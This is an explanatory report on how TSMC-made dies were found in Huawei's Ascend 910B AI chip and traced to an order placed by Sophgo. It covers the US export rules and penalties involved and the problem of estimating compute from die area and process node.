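# TSMC-made Huawei Ascend dies ordered through Sophgo, and the problem of counting compute by process node

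## Huawei's Ascend chips, foundries and process nodes

The Ascend 910B is an AI chip from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Until October 2024, outside analysts widely believed that SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactured it. That month TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, found inside it a processor made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that US rules had barred from supplying Huawei in 2020. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that TSMC had cut off a customer. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions. The processor matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip firm, had ordered from TSMC.

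To count a country's compute, meaning the calculating power of the chips it holds, it matters who made the chips. If SMIC made the 910B, estimates of SMIC's output limit how many 910Bs there can be, and the chips in Huawei's servers are evidence of what Chinese factories can do. If TSMC made many of them, both inferences fail, because the chips came from a stock that no Chinese factory produced and that Huawei may be unable to replenish. Foundries also differ in how many transistors they can fit into a square millimetre of chip, which affects how much computing that area is likely to do. States that agreed to limit AI compute would face the same difficulty, and would have to decide how to treat chips that one side's foundries had made for the other before the limit began.

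### From wafer to packaged chip

A foundry builds transistors and wiring layer by layer on a wafer, a round silicon disc 300 mm across, using light to print the pattern of each layer. One wafer carries many copies of the same rectangular circuit. A saw separates the copies, and each one is a die.

Huawei presented the design of the first Ascend 910 at the Hot Chips industry conference on 19 August 2019 (Cutress 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*). The chip's compute die, which Huawei calls Vitruvian, measures 31.25 by 14.6 mm, or about 456 mm². Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated that 120 dies of this size fit on a wafer, allowing 0.1 mm between dies for the saw and 3 mm of unusable rim. The dies cover roughly 77% of the wafer, and most of the rest is wasted at the edge, where rectangles fit badly into a circle.

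Some of the 120 dies will not work. The share that do is the yield, which tends to fall as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The wafer gives 60 good dies at a 50% yield and 96 at 80%, so the number of wafers alone does not determine the number of chips. Designers can still sell some defective dies by switching off the damaged parts. The 910's compute die has 32 AI cores (identical blocks that share the work), and CSET found that Huawei sold models with 30 to 32 of them active.

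A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, such as "7 nm", is a label rather than a measurement of any particular part of the transistor. The node largely determines transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Several processes, including TSMC's N7 and N7+ and SMIC's N+2, are labelled 7 nm but may differ in density. TSMC made the Ascend 910's compute die on N7+, according to the summary of TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. This process prints a few of the chip's layers with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns.

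Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 use the same kind of core on different process nodes, so the company's own slides allow a rough check on the effect of changing node. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), the deck for the Hot Chips talk, gives the dimensions of the core's main calculating unit on both chips. The unit measures 3.08 by 1.73 mm (5.3 mm²) on the 310, a small chip made on a 12 nm process, and 1.6 by 1.2 mm (1.9 mm²) on the 910, so it takes up a little over a third of the area on the newer process. The comparison looks fair, because each core does about 16,000 eight-bit operations per clock cycle on either chip, based on core counts and clock speeds from a TechInsights profile of the two. The 910 also runs at twice the clock speed, partly because Huawei ran the 310 slowly to save power.

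Packaging is the step in which a company, often not the foundry, mounts one or more dies on a common base and wires them together into a part a server can use. The finished Ascend 910 holds eight dies, counting each memory stack as one, and Liao and colleagues listed the dies' areas.

| Part of the Ascend 910 package | Number | Area of each |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die (Vitruvian) | 1 | 456 mm² |
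| Input-output die (Nimbus) | 1 | 168 mm² |
| Memory stack | 4 | 96 mm² |
| Dummy die | 2 | 110 mm² |

The dies in the package total 1,228 mm², of which the compute die makes up only 37%. The input-output die handles traffic with the rest of the server and gains little from a dense process, so Huawei used an older one, which was 16 nm according to CSET and "likely" 12 or 16 nm according to TechInsights. The dummy dies keep the package mechanically even and compute nothing. Measuring such a chip by its silicon area therefore requires identifying the dies in the package and deciding which to count.

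The memory stacks are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the compute die so that data travels a short distance over many wires. The 910 has 32 GB of HBM. Xu (2020), a later Huawei deck also titled *DaVinci*, gives the same figure. The four stacks together deliver 1,228 GB per second. Liao and colleagues estimate that the calculating units could take in data about 2,000 times faster than HBM supplies it, and the design makes up the difference by reusing data held in small memories on the compute die. An AI chip of this class needs HBM, so bare compute dies can't become AI chips until someone obtains the memory and does the packaging.

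US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) as the standard measure of a chip's speed. TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. In 2019 Huawei rated the Ascend 910 at 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 256 × 16 = 4,096. On 8-bit numbers the rating doubles to 512 trillion, but the TPP is still 512 × 8 = 4,096. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from appearing faster merely because it works with shorter numbers. TPP is a theoretical peak, and how near a chip comes to it in use depends a good deal on memory and software.

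### Why a US rule applies to a Taiwanese factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to its Entity List with effect from 16 May 2019 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Sellers need a licence to supply a listed organisation with US-controlled goods or technology, and BIS may refuse one if the sale would harm national security or foreign policy interests (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019).

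The listing did not stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It covered only items under US export jurisdiction, and a die made in Taiwan to a Chinese design generally fell outside that. Three months after the listing, Huawei presented the TSMC-made Ascend 910 at Hot Chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap by extending its rules to chips made with certain equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, US jurisdiction already covered some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), in force from 15 May of that year, widened the rule for Huawei. A chip made abroad now needed a US licence if Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed the design and the foundry used essential equipment, including testing equipment, that was itself a product of specified American technology or software,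 wherever that equipment was made. The equipment condition is easy to meet. Making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and TSMC could not have kept its advanced lines running without them in 2020.

The first condition still let Huawei buy chips that other firms had designed, as commenters pointed out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, dropped the test of who had designed the chip. The control now covered any chip from such a factory, "no matter from whose design", if the seller knew that it would go into a part or piece of equipment that Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a purchaser, intermediary or end user in the deal. The rule also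 added 38 more affiliates to the list, because the bureau expected that Huawei would otherwise use them to get round the restrictions.

Whether this rule applies depends on what the supplier knows, even though it reads like a complete ban. When commenters on the May version asked how a supplier could look so deeply into its customers' supply chains, BIS referred them to its existing definition of "knowledge" and its guidance on knowing one's customer. A foundry that does not know Huawei is behind an order, and has no reason to suspect it, has little basis for refusing the order. This leaves an opening for a proxy buyer, a firm that orders goods in its own name for another firm that is barred from buying them.

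BIS allowed chips already in production before 15 May 2020 to go to Huawei if they shipped before midnight on 14 September, and it refused a commenter's request to extend the deadline to November. TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020), although Huawei was then its second-largest customer. In its 2020 annual report, TSMC gave 15 September as the date all shipments to Huawei ended. Huawei could keep renting out the Ascend 910s it already had through its cloud service, but TechInsights judged that it could no longer supply systems built on them.

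### Counting compute by silicon area

Multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each gives a total for compute, but the TPP usually comes from the company that designed the chip, and the Ascend line shows that such figures can be imprecise. In 2019 Huawei rated the 910 at 256 trillion operations per second. CSET later found five models of the first-generation 910, the fastest apparently capable of 320 trillion. Huawei's documents put the top 910B model at 400 trillion, but CSET traced a quarter of the advertised gain of 80 trillion to Huawei counting the operations of a second type of calculating unit, which it had previously left out. The documents also list two 910B models with the same number of cores and clock speed but different performance, which CSET attributed to an error in the listed clock speed.

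A designer can do all of that honestly, but one with a reason to mislead has many ways to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2025 that customers trying to evade its controls may misstate what their chips can do, and that the foundry is poorly placed to catch them. Contracts may forbid the foundry from examining the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS therefore preferred verifiable measures, such as the number of transistors and the process node, which the foundry knows because it runs the process.

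Silicon area has a similar appeal, because an inspector can open a package and measure the die, or count the wafers a factory has processed, and the result doesn't depend on the chip's label, its clock speed or how operations are added up. Area alone would mislead, though, because a square millimetre on an old node holds far fewer transistors than one on a new node. Node-adjusted area accounting corrects for this by estimating a party's compute as its silicon area multiplied by a factor that depends on the process node, so 100 mm² of 7 nm-class silicon counts for more than 100 mm² of 12 nm silicon. Huawei's engineers made a similar adjustment in the Hot Chips deck, restating the areas of an AI core and a graphics core as if both were on a 12 nm process before comparing their output.

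Applying the factor requires knowing the node. TSMC and its customer know which process was used for a given wafer, but an outsider with a finished chip has to work it out from the silicon. Establishing which foundry made a die, and on which node, is called process-node attribution. Inferring this from the product's history is quicker but less reliable. For the 910B, CSET inferred SMIC's N+2 process from the 2020 cut-off and press reports, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which used photographs of the die, repeated the belief that it was SMIC's N+1.

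## From SMIC to TSMC: how the maker of the Ascend 910B was identified

Before October 2024, analysts attributed the Ascend 910B to SMIC largely by elimination. The chip first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, two years after TSMC's last shipments to Huawei. CSET interpreted the gap as the time Huawei needed to redesign the chip for a Chinese factory, and SMIC was the natural candidate.

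Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in September 2023, made the idea that SMIC had made the Ascend 910B credible. TechInsights took one apart within a day. Its main processor, the Kirin 9000s, measured 107 mm², with features finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of known 5 nm processes. Further measurements of the transistors and the lowest wiring layers placed it in the 7 nm class, and identifying marks of the process pointed to SMIC. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* names the process as N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm generation, which does not use extreme ultraviolet light.

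So SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips for Huawei after the cut-off. This didn't settle who made the 910B, because a foundry that can make a phone processor may still struggle to make a much larger AI die in quantity.

Press reports in 2024 treated SMIC as the maker of the 910B and suggested that production was going badly. According to Asia Times, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on 25 June that a shortage of machine parts was holding up the 910B, and two days later South Korea's Chosun Daily put the yield at about 20%. Yet commentators expected 500,000 chips to be supplied that year, and Chinese media had not reported a shortage, even though Huawei had said in July 2023 that it would expand its AI clusters from 4,000 cards to 16,000. Such low yields are hard to reconcile with a plentiful supply if SMIC was the only source.

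### Inferring a foundry from die size and core count

CSET also used core counts from Huawei's technical documents, which list only 20 to 25 active AI cores for the 910B models, against at least 30 for the first generation. It offered two explanations for the drop, both of which assumed that SMIC was the maker. Huawei might have kept a 32-core die of about the same size and disabled the many defective cores. Or it might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores, to get more chips from SMIC's scarce wafers. In CSET's example of the smaller die, removing six cores shrinks it from 456 to 422 mm² and raises the number that fit on a wafer from 120 to 131.

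Photographs of the two dies fit neither explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, Kurnalsalts, who publishes die photographs online, measured the 910B's compute die at 21.32 by 31.22 mm. That is 665.6 mm², 46% larger than the 910's compute die. The 910B's die appears to have 25 cores in total, so Huawei designed it with fewer cores rather than switching off seven of 32.

Tom's Hardware still attributed the die to SMIC, and considered two reasons why it might have grown. SMIC's process might pack transistors less densely than TSMC's N7+, or Huawei might have enhanced the cores so much that they needed more room. Tom's Hardware found the density explanation unsurprising and the redesign unlikely, but did not say why.

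However, the difference in density between the foundries' processes is unlikely to explain the larger die on its own. If Huawei had only changed foundries, the same circuits would have needed more than 46% more area on SMIC's process, because the new die is 46% larger and has seven fewer cores. The known gap between the foundries is much smaller. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, put SMIC's earliest 7 nm-class process at 89 million transistors per mm², which he considered very similar to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Measurements published in 2026, set out below, imply that a basic logic cell of a given width takes about 16% more area on SMIC's N+2 than on N6, a later member of TSMC's 7 nm family. The gap between N+2 and N7+ may be somewhat different.

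The 910B also had known design changes that would make its die larger. CSET had noted that each 910B core has two vector units (a type of calculating circuit), up from one in the older core, and that the memory shared by all the cores grew from 32 to 192 MB. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* likewise described reworked cores and more on-chip memory.

In a Huawei phone chip made on N+2, a 128-kilobyte memory block takes up 0.0477 mm², so the extra 160 MB would need roughly 61 mm². That is under a third of the die's 209 mm² growth, and smaller memories inside each core would offset part of the added area. The rest of the growth must come from the cores, the wiring, the process or some combination of these, but the reported measurements are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

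The area of a die depends on its design as well as its process, so measuring the area and counting the cores is not enough to work out the density unless the contents of the cores are also known. A TSMC die with an extensive redesign could therefore look much like a SMIC die with a modest one. Huawei's phone processors show how little area reveals about the maker. The Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process, measures 105 mm², while the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on its 7 nm process, is only 2% larger.

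### Features that tell two 7 nm-class processes apart

Analysts identify the foundry that made a die by cutting through it and measuring its smallest structures under an electron microscope. Designers choose the size of a die and the number of its cores, but they build its logic from the foundry's standard cells, small blocks of transistors that have a fixed height. The foundry also sets the minimum spacing, or pitch, between neighbouring transistor gates and between neighbouring wires in each layer.

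STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured these features for the teardown laboratory of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. They compared a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's successor to N+2, with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, and reported how much the features had changed from N+2 to N+3. The N+2 values below follow from those comparisons.

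| Feature | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Wire pitch, layer M1 | 42 nm | 57 nm |
| M1 wires per gate | 3 for every 2 | 1 for every 1 |
| Wire pitch, layer M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Wire pitch, layer M3 | 44 nm | 40 nm |

No single row is enough to identify the maker. TSMC's N6 has one M1 wire for each gate, but TSMC used the same three-to-two ratio as SMIC on N7+, the process of the original Ascend 910, so finding that ratio in a 910B would not rule out TSMC. The M2 values differ by only 2 nm, and STEEL Team and colleagues measured N6's M2 pitch at about 43 nm in one cross-section, which they attributed to sparse wiring at that spot. Foundries also offer more than one cell design on a process, so a different cell height does not always mean a different maker.

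Identifying the maker therefore depends on matching many features. The memory cells in a chip's caches are useful because N+2's are unusually large for the 7 nm class and an AI chip contains a great many of them. Transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, also differ in shape. STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+3's fins are taller and narrower than N6's.

SMIC's reputation for copying TSMC makes the comparison harder in principle. Jones acknowledged that SMIC may have adopted elements of TSMC's first 7 nm process, but he found many differences. The earliest SMIC version spaced its gates and wires as far apart as TSMC's 10 nm process did, and recovered the lost density with shorter cells and narrower gaps between them. According to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, TechInsights also found several similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process, along with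 looser spacing that set SMIC's process apart from N7+.

### October 2024

According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models, and sanded down its processor. Asia Times dated the resulting report, *Huawei Ascend 910B AI Trainer – Die Analysis*, to 9 October. TechInsights had expected a chip that the media described as made by SMIC, but it concluded that TSMC had made the processor.

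TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, according to an unnamed person quoted by Reuters (The Japan Times, 2024). That warning prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department. An unnamed Taiwanese official told Reuters that the episode could be traced back to 11 October at the earliest. The official said that TSMC informed the Taiwanese and American authorities, opened an investigation and suspended shipments to a client in mainland China in the middle of the month. The official would not name the client.

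On 18 October, The Information reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. Bloomberg reported the teardown on 22 October (*Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, Bloomberg Law, 2024), citing people who asked not to be named because the TechInsights report was not public. Bloomberg saw the finding as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own. TSMC confirmed on 23 October that it had notified the US government, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and Reuters reported the suspended shipments the same day.

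On 26 October the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin identified the client as Sophgo, citing two people familiar with the matter who said it had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. The Information named Sophgo the same day, also citing two people. According to its report, as summarized in TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024), the Commerce Department and TSMC had found that the chips made for Sophgo had designs "similar" to those of Huawei's AI chips. "Similar" is weaker than "matched", and both outlets may have spoken to the same people.

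The Financial Times reported instead that TSMC itself raised the alarm after a customer ordered a chip resembling the 910B. Tom's Hardware's retelling, *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls*, says that TSMC uncovered the attempt and refused the order. That is hard to reconcile with a TSMC die already being on a Huawei card. TSMC may have searched its orders after hearing from TechInsights and found the matching design, or it may have refused a separate, later order. Public reports don't establish which happened.

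TechInsights sells its analyses to subscribers, so the evidence behind the attribution remains private. In TechInsights (2025), the firm confirmed that it had completed package and die analyses of the 910B the year before, but it did not describe the results. The public does not have the measurements that distinguished TSMC from SMIC. It also does not know which TSMC process the firm identified, whether the die has the same area as the one Kurnalsalts photographed, or whether anything on the card showed when TSMC had made the die. Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator. One card is enough to show that TSMC made some 910B dies, but not to show what share of them SMIC made.

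Outsiders still have some reason to trust the result. TechInsights had identified SMIC's process in the Kirin 9000s a year earlier, so it knew what an SMIC die looked like and had no obvious bias toward attributing chips to TSMC. TSMC also reacted as if the finding were correct. Notebookcheck reported that a later teardown found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's two-die successor to the 910B, as well.

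### Three explanations for a TSMC die

When the news broke, it was unclear whether anyone had broken a rule. heise online listed three possibilities: Huawei was using chips it had bought before the 2020 cut-off, TSMC was still making chips for Huawei directly or through third parties, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected.

It was reasonable to guess that the chips came from a stockpile, since Huawei had reportedly bought chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and at the end of 2023 it launched a laptop with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* also thought it possible that Huawei was selling from old stock, but doubted that the stock could cover sales of more than half a million processors in 2024 alone. The same article speculated that the US government might have licensed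 the sales. TSMC denied supplying Huawei at all after mid-September 2020, which is evidence against this.

A teardown can establish who made a die and on which process, but it might not distinguish a die bought legally in August 2020 from one bought through a front company in 2023. Sophgo, a separate firm, had ordered the matching design from TSMC, which points to production for a third party. The order also makes the copying theory unnecessary, because TSMC would be unlikely to have an order for the same design if SMIC had made the die. The match does not rule out that Huawei also held some older TSMC dies.

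### Sophgo and how a proxy order works

Sophgo (Xiamen Sophgo Technologies) designs processors but has no factory. It grew out of Bitmain, a Chinese company founded in 2013 that became a leading maker of Bitcoin mining machines. Bitmain began selling AI chips under the Sophon brand in 2016. After a fight between Bitmain's founders, Micree Zhan and Jihan Wu, the AI business became Sophgo in 2020, according to Sun (2024), in *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*. Asia Times dated Sophgo's founding to April 2019 and named Zhan as its founder. Company records showed that Zhan held 22% of Sophgo and a firm controlled by its executives held 33.1%.

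Sophgo sold processors for video analysis and city management, and in 2024 it released an AI chip, the BM1690. TSMC made these chips, hundreds of thousands of them in recent years according to public records Sun cited. An order from Sophgo for a large AI die would therefore have been less strange than one from a firm with no history.

Sophgo's links to Huawei before the affair were weak. TMTPost, a Chinese news site, reported that Sophgo's first legal representative was a former Huawei employee, who left in 2021, and that a Bitmain unit had worked with Huawei on Bitcoin wallets for phones in 2018. The article disappeared from the Chinese internet the same day. People often move between technology companies, and working together on a wallet is very different from ordering AI chips on another firm's behalf.

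In a proxy order, the proxy holds an account with the foundry in its own name, submits the design as its own work and pays for the wafers. The foundry makes and ships the wafers, and the buyer has them cut up and packaged in China. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) relayed this description from unnamed industry sources, who called Huawei's use of proxies an open secret. The arrangement relies on the foundry making only the die. Packaging happens later and elsewhere, so the foundry need never see the Huawei processor that the die ends up in.

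Getting an account is harder. Li reported in *Unveiling Sophgo* that TSMC asks new Chinese clients for detailed documents on what their products are for and where they will go, especially for computing chips, and turns many of them away. Rejected firms often go to design-service companies such as Alchip and Global Unichip, which place orders with TSMC for smaller customers. After the teardown became known, Alchip denied any involvement with Huawei. An existing customer such as Sophgo had already passed TSMC's checks, which would make it more useful as a proxy.

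TrendForce went further than the evidence when it cited Reuters as saying that Huawei had ordered its chips through Sophgo. Reuters had reported a matching order and the suspended shipments, but could not determine how the chip got into the Huawei product.

### The denials

Sophgo said in a statement on 27 October that it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It said that it had complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove that it was unconnected to the Huawei investigation. It did not deny that TSMC had cut it off. The passages that news outlets quoted do not explain why Sophgo had ordered a die that matched Huawei's. Sophgo could be telling the truth if a buyer had resold its chips to Huawei without its knowledge, but it would still have to explain how it came to own the design.

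Bitmain said a day later that it was not involved and called reports to the contrary "false and baseless". Prosecutors in Taiwan had raided its operations there in 2021 and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting Taiwanese engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines, according to Prothom Alo's reprint of the Reuters story, *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*. That case concerned hiring and is not evidence about the Sophgo orders.

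Quartz quoted Huawei as saying it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rule change, which could be literally true if another company had placed the orders. Huawei also claimed that it had never launched the 910B. That is much harder to believe, because CSET had found the chip in technical documents for servers, on Huawei's own cloud service, and in purchases by the Chinese technology companies Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek.

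TSMC said it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020", had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative and was not aware of being under investigation. It did not deny making the die. If TSMC dealt only with Sophgo and believed the chips were Sophgo's, both its statement and the teardown can be correct.

### What the evidence supports

The presence of a TSMC die in a Huawei product is about as well established as a private laboratory report allows. TechInsights did the analysis, TSMC notified two governments, and none of the companies publicly offered a different identification of the die. The claim that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered rests mainly on anonymous sources, though two news organizations reported it separately and TSMC did stop supplying Sophgo. The US government acted on the same understanding when it put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025.

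The route from Sophgo to Huawei is much less clear. The Information's report did not confirm that Sophgo had supplied Huawei directly. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, called Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained dies in 2023 and 2024. That is a lawmaker's description, and it leaves open who supplied the design to Sophgo, who paid for the wafers, whether the dies passed through other firms, and how many people at Sophgo knew.

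The hardest question is how much TSMC knew, which matters legally because the 2020 rule depends on a supplier's knowledge. heise online thought that no front company could order chips from TSMC without TSMC realizing what it was making, unless the 910B had been redesigned so extensively that TSMC could not connect it with the Ascend 910. Tom's Hardware initially called it impossible to sneak such a design past TSMC. A few days later, in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Shilov wrote that the Tom's Hardware newsroom had debated whether the method could work for advanced processors, and conceded that it evidently could.

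By April 2025 Tom's Hardware held that a foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it (*TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). It still thought this order should have raised suspicion, because it was for a die with tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known affiliate of a company that makes Bitcoin-mining machines. That is a fair point, but Sophgo had AI chips of its own, which makes the order look less suspicious.

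If TSMC made the die that Kurnalsalts photographed, that die was 46% larger than the Ascend 910's, with a different number of cores and a new core design. An engineer comparing the two outlines would not have recognized them as the same chip. Someone who examined the cores closely might have noticed that they were related, since CSET judged the two generations' core designs to be very similar from documents alone. It is not public whether anyone at TSMC looked that closely, or whether its contract with Sophgo gave it the right to.

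## US action against Sophgo and TSMC

The Commerce Department was talking to TSMC before the public knew about the die. According to the Taipei Times, BIS officials met TSMC executives in mid-October 2024 to discuss the foundry's supply chain, including whether third-party distributors might be giving China access to restricted technology. When reporters asked about an investigation, the department said it knew of the reports but could not comment.

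### The order of November 2024

TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo when, in early November, the department extended the halt to a class of chips for Chinese customers. Freifeld and Potkin, in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips*, cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that the department had sent TSMC a letter restricting exports to China of AI accelerator and graphics processor chips made on 7 nm or finer processes. TSMC told the affected customers that it would suspend shipments from Monday, 11 November. Ijiwei, a Chinese chip-industry news site, had reported the same date the Friday before. The department declined to comment.

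Such a letter is known as an "is informed" letter, because BIS's regulations require a licence once the bureau has informed a company that it needs one. It binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send it without the long process of writing a rule. In 2022 the department used such letters to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's exports of AI chips to China, and later turned the restrictions into rules that applied to all companies. In November 2024 a letter was also the quickest option, since the Biden administration still had not issued the new chip rules it had planned for August. BIS similarly followed the TSMC letter with its foundry due diligence rule two months later.

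Before the order, whether a chip for a Chinese customer needed a licence depended largely on its performance, which TSMC might know only from the customer. The order's restrictions reportedly depended on the process node, which TSMC always knows, and on the chip's use, which it still has to learn partly from the customer. *US to TSMC* (Nusca, 2024) described the restricted designs as those used in "larger" AI chips, so die size may also have mattered.

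Many of the customers that lost their supply had not been publicly suspected of helping Huawei. Freifeld and Potkin reported that the halt would let the US government check whether other companies were diverting chips to Huawei, which suggests that officials did not assume Sophgo was the only proxy buyer.

### Sophgo on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo to the Entity List, effective 16 January 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) has entries for 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Most have Sophgo, Sophon or a related Chinese term in their names, but a few, such as Quliang Electronics and PowerAir, do not. Listing affiliates makes it harder for a company to keep operating under another name, which is also why BIS added more Huawei affiliates in 2020.

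The Bureau of Industry and Security said it acted against Sophgo and the other companies because they had contributed to advanced computing chips that further China's weapons development and high-tech surveillance, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". In its press release, the bureau instead described them as acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's production of advanced chips.

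South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) tied the listing directly to the teardown, which is very likely right given the timing and the mention of Huawei. However, BIS did not mention TSMC or the Ascend 910B in its grounds, and it cited a "risk of diversion" rather than accusing Sophgo of having supplied Huawei. BIS also didn't need to prove that Sophgo had broken any rule. A committee of officials from several departments can list a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote.

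The listing is therefore weak evidence about how the dies reached Huawei, but its effect on Sophgo was severe. Suppliers now need a licence to send the 16 companies anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS refuses applications by default. The entries' "footnote 4" designation extends the requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology, much as the 2020 rule did for Huawei. This bars Sophgo from TSMC's advanced lines for chips of any kind, including the video-analysis processors it had bought for years. BIS let goods already in transit on 16 January arrive without a new licence until 18 February.

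### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle an investigation into its work for Sophgo. The story, as reprinted by Claims Journal, said two people familiar with the matter based the figure on the maximum fine under the export rules, which is up to twice the value of the transactions that broke them. A maximum fine of $1 billion or more implies at least $500 million of prohibited sales. The Commerce Department has not published the value of Sophgo's orders, and the story did not indicate that the department had decided on a penalty.

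A case of this kind usually begins when the department sends a proposed charging letter to a company it believes has broken the rules. The letter normally gives the dates and value of the alleged violations and the formula for the civil penalty, and the company has 30 days to respond. Companies often negotiate a settlement at this stage. Reuters found no public action against TSMC at the time.

The story compared the possible fine with BIS's 2023 settlement with Seagate, an American hard disk drive maker. Seagate paid $300 million over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion. The formula would have allowed a fine of about $2.2 billion, so Seagate paid roughly 14% of the maximum. Seagate also knew who its customer was, because it shipped the drives directly to Huawei.

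Two settlements in 2026 widen the range. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, paid more than $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million. This was the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026). The last column of the table applies each company's penalty rate to $500 million of sales, the smallest amount for which the maximum reaches $1 billion.

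| Company and year | Customer | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales | Same rate on $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | about $140 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
| Bosch, 2026 | Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | $250 million |

The same orders could thus cost TSMC from about $140 million to $1 billion, depending on which precedent the department followed. Three cases are too few to show a trend, and the Bosch settlement came after the much harsher one with Applied Materials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in March 2025 that the administration would seek "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines". Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reported a later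 claim by the Commerce and Justice Departments that export-control penalties had risen 18-fold compared with those under the Biden administration.

### What TSMC would have to have known

US rules limit TSMC's work for Chinese customers in two ways, and the government would have to prove different things under each. The 2020 Huawei rule applies only if the seller knew of Huawei's part in the deal. BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts. But if Sophgo deceived TSMC and nothing pointed to Huawei, a charge under this rule would be hard to sustain.

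BIS introduced controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Under these controls, TSMC needs a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China, whether or not Huawei is the end user. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, so the dispute would be about whether the controls covered the die. Under the 2023 version, a TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring an AI chip under control, and Huawei's rating for the top 910B model works out at 6,400. If the Sophgo die could reach that speed, it was well over the threshold. What Sophgo told TSMC about the die's speed is not public. Shipping dates could matter too, because some of the dies may have shipped under the 2022 version, which also set a condition on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips.

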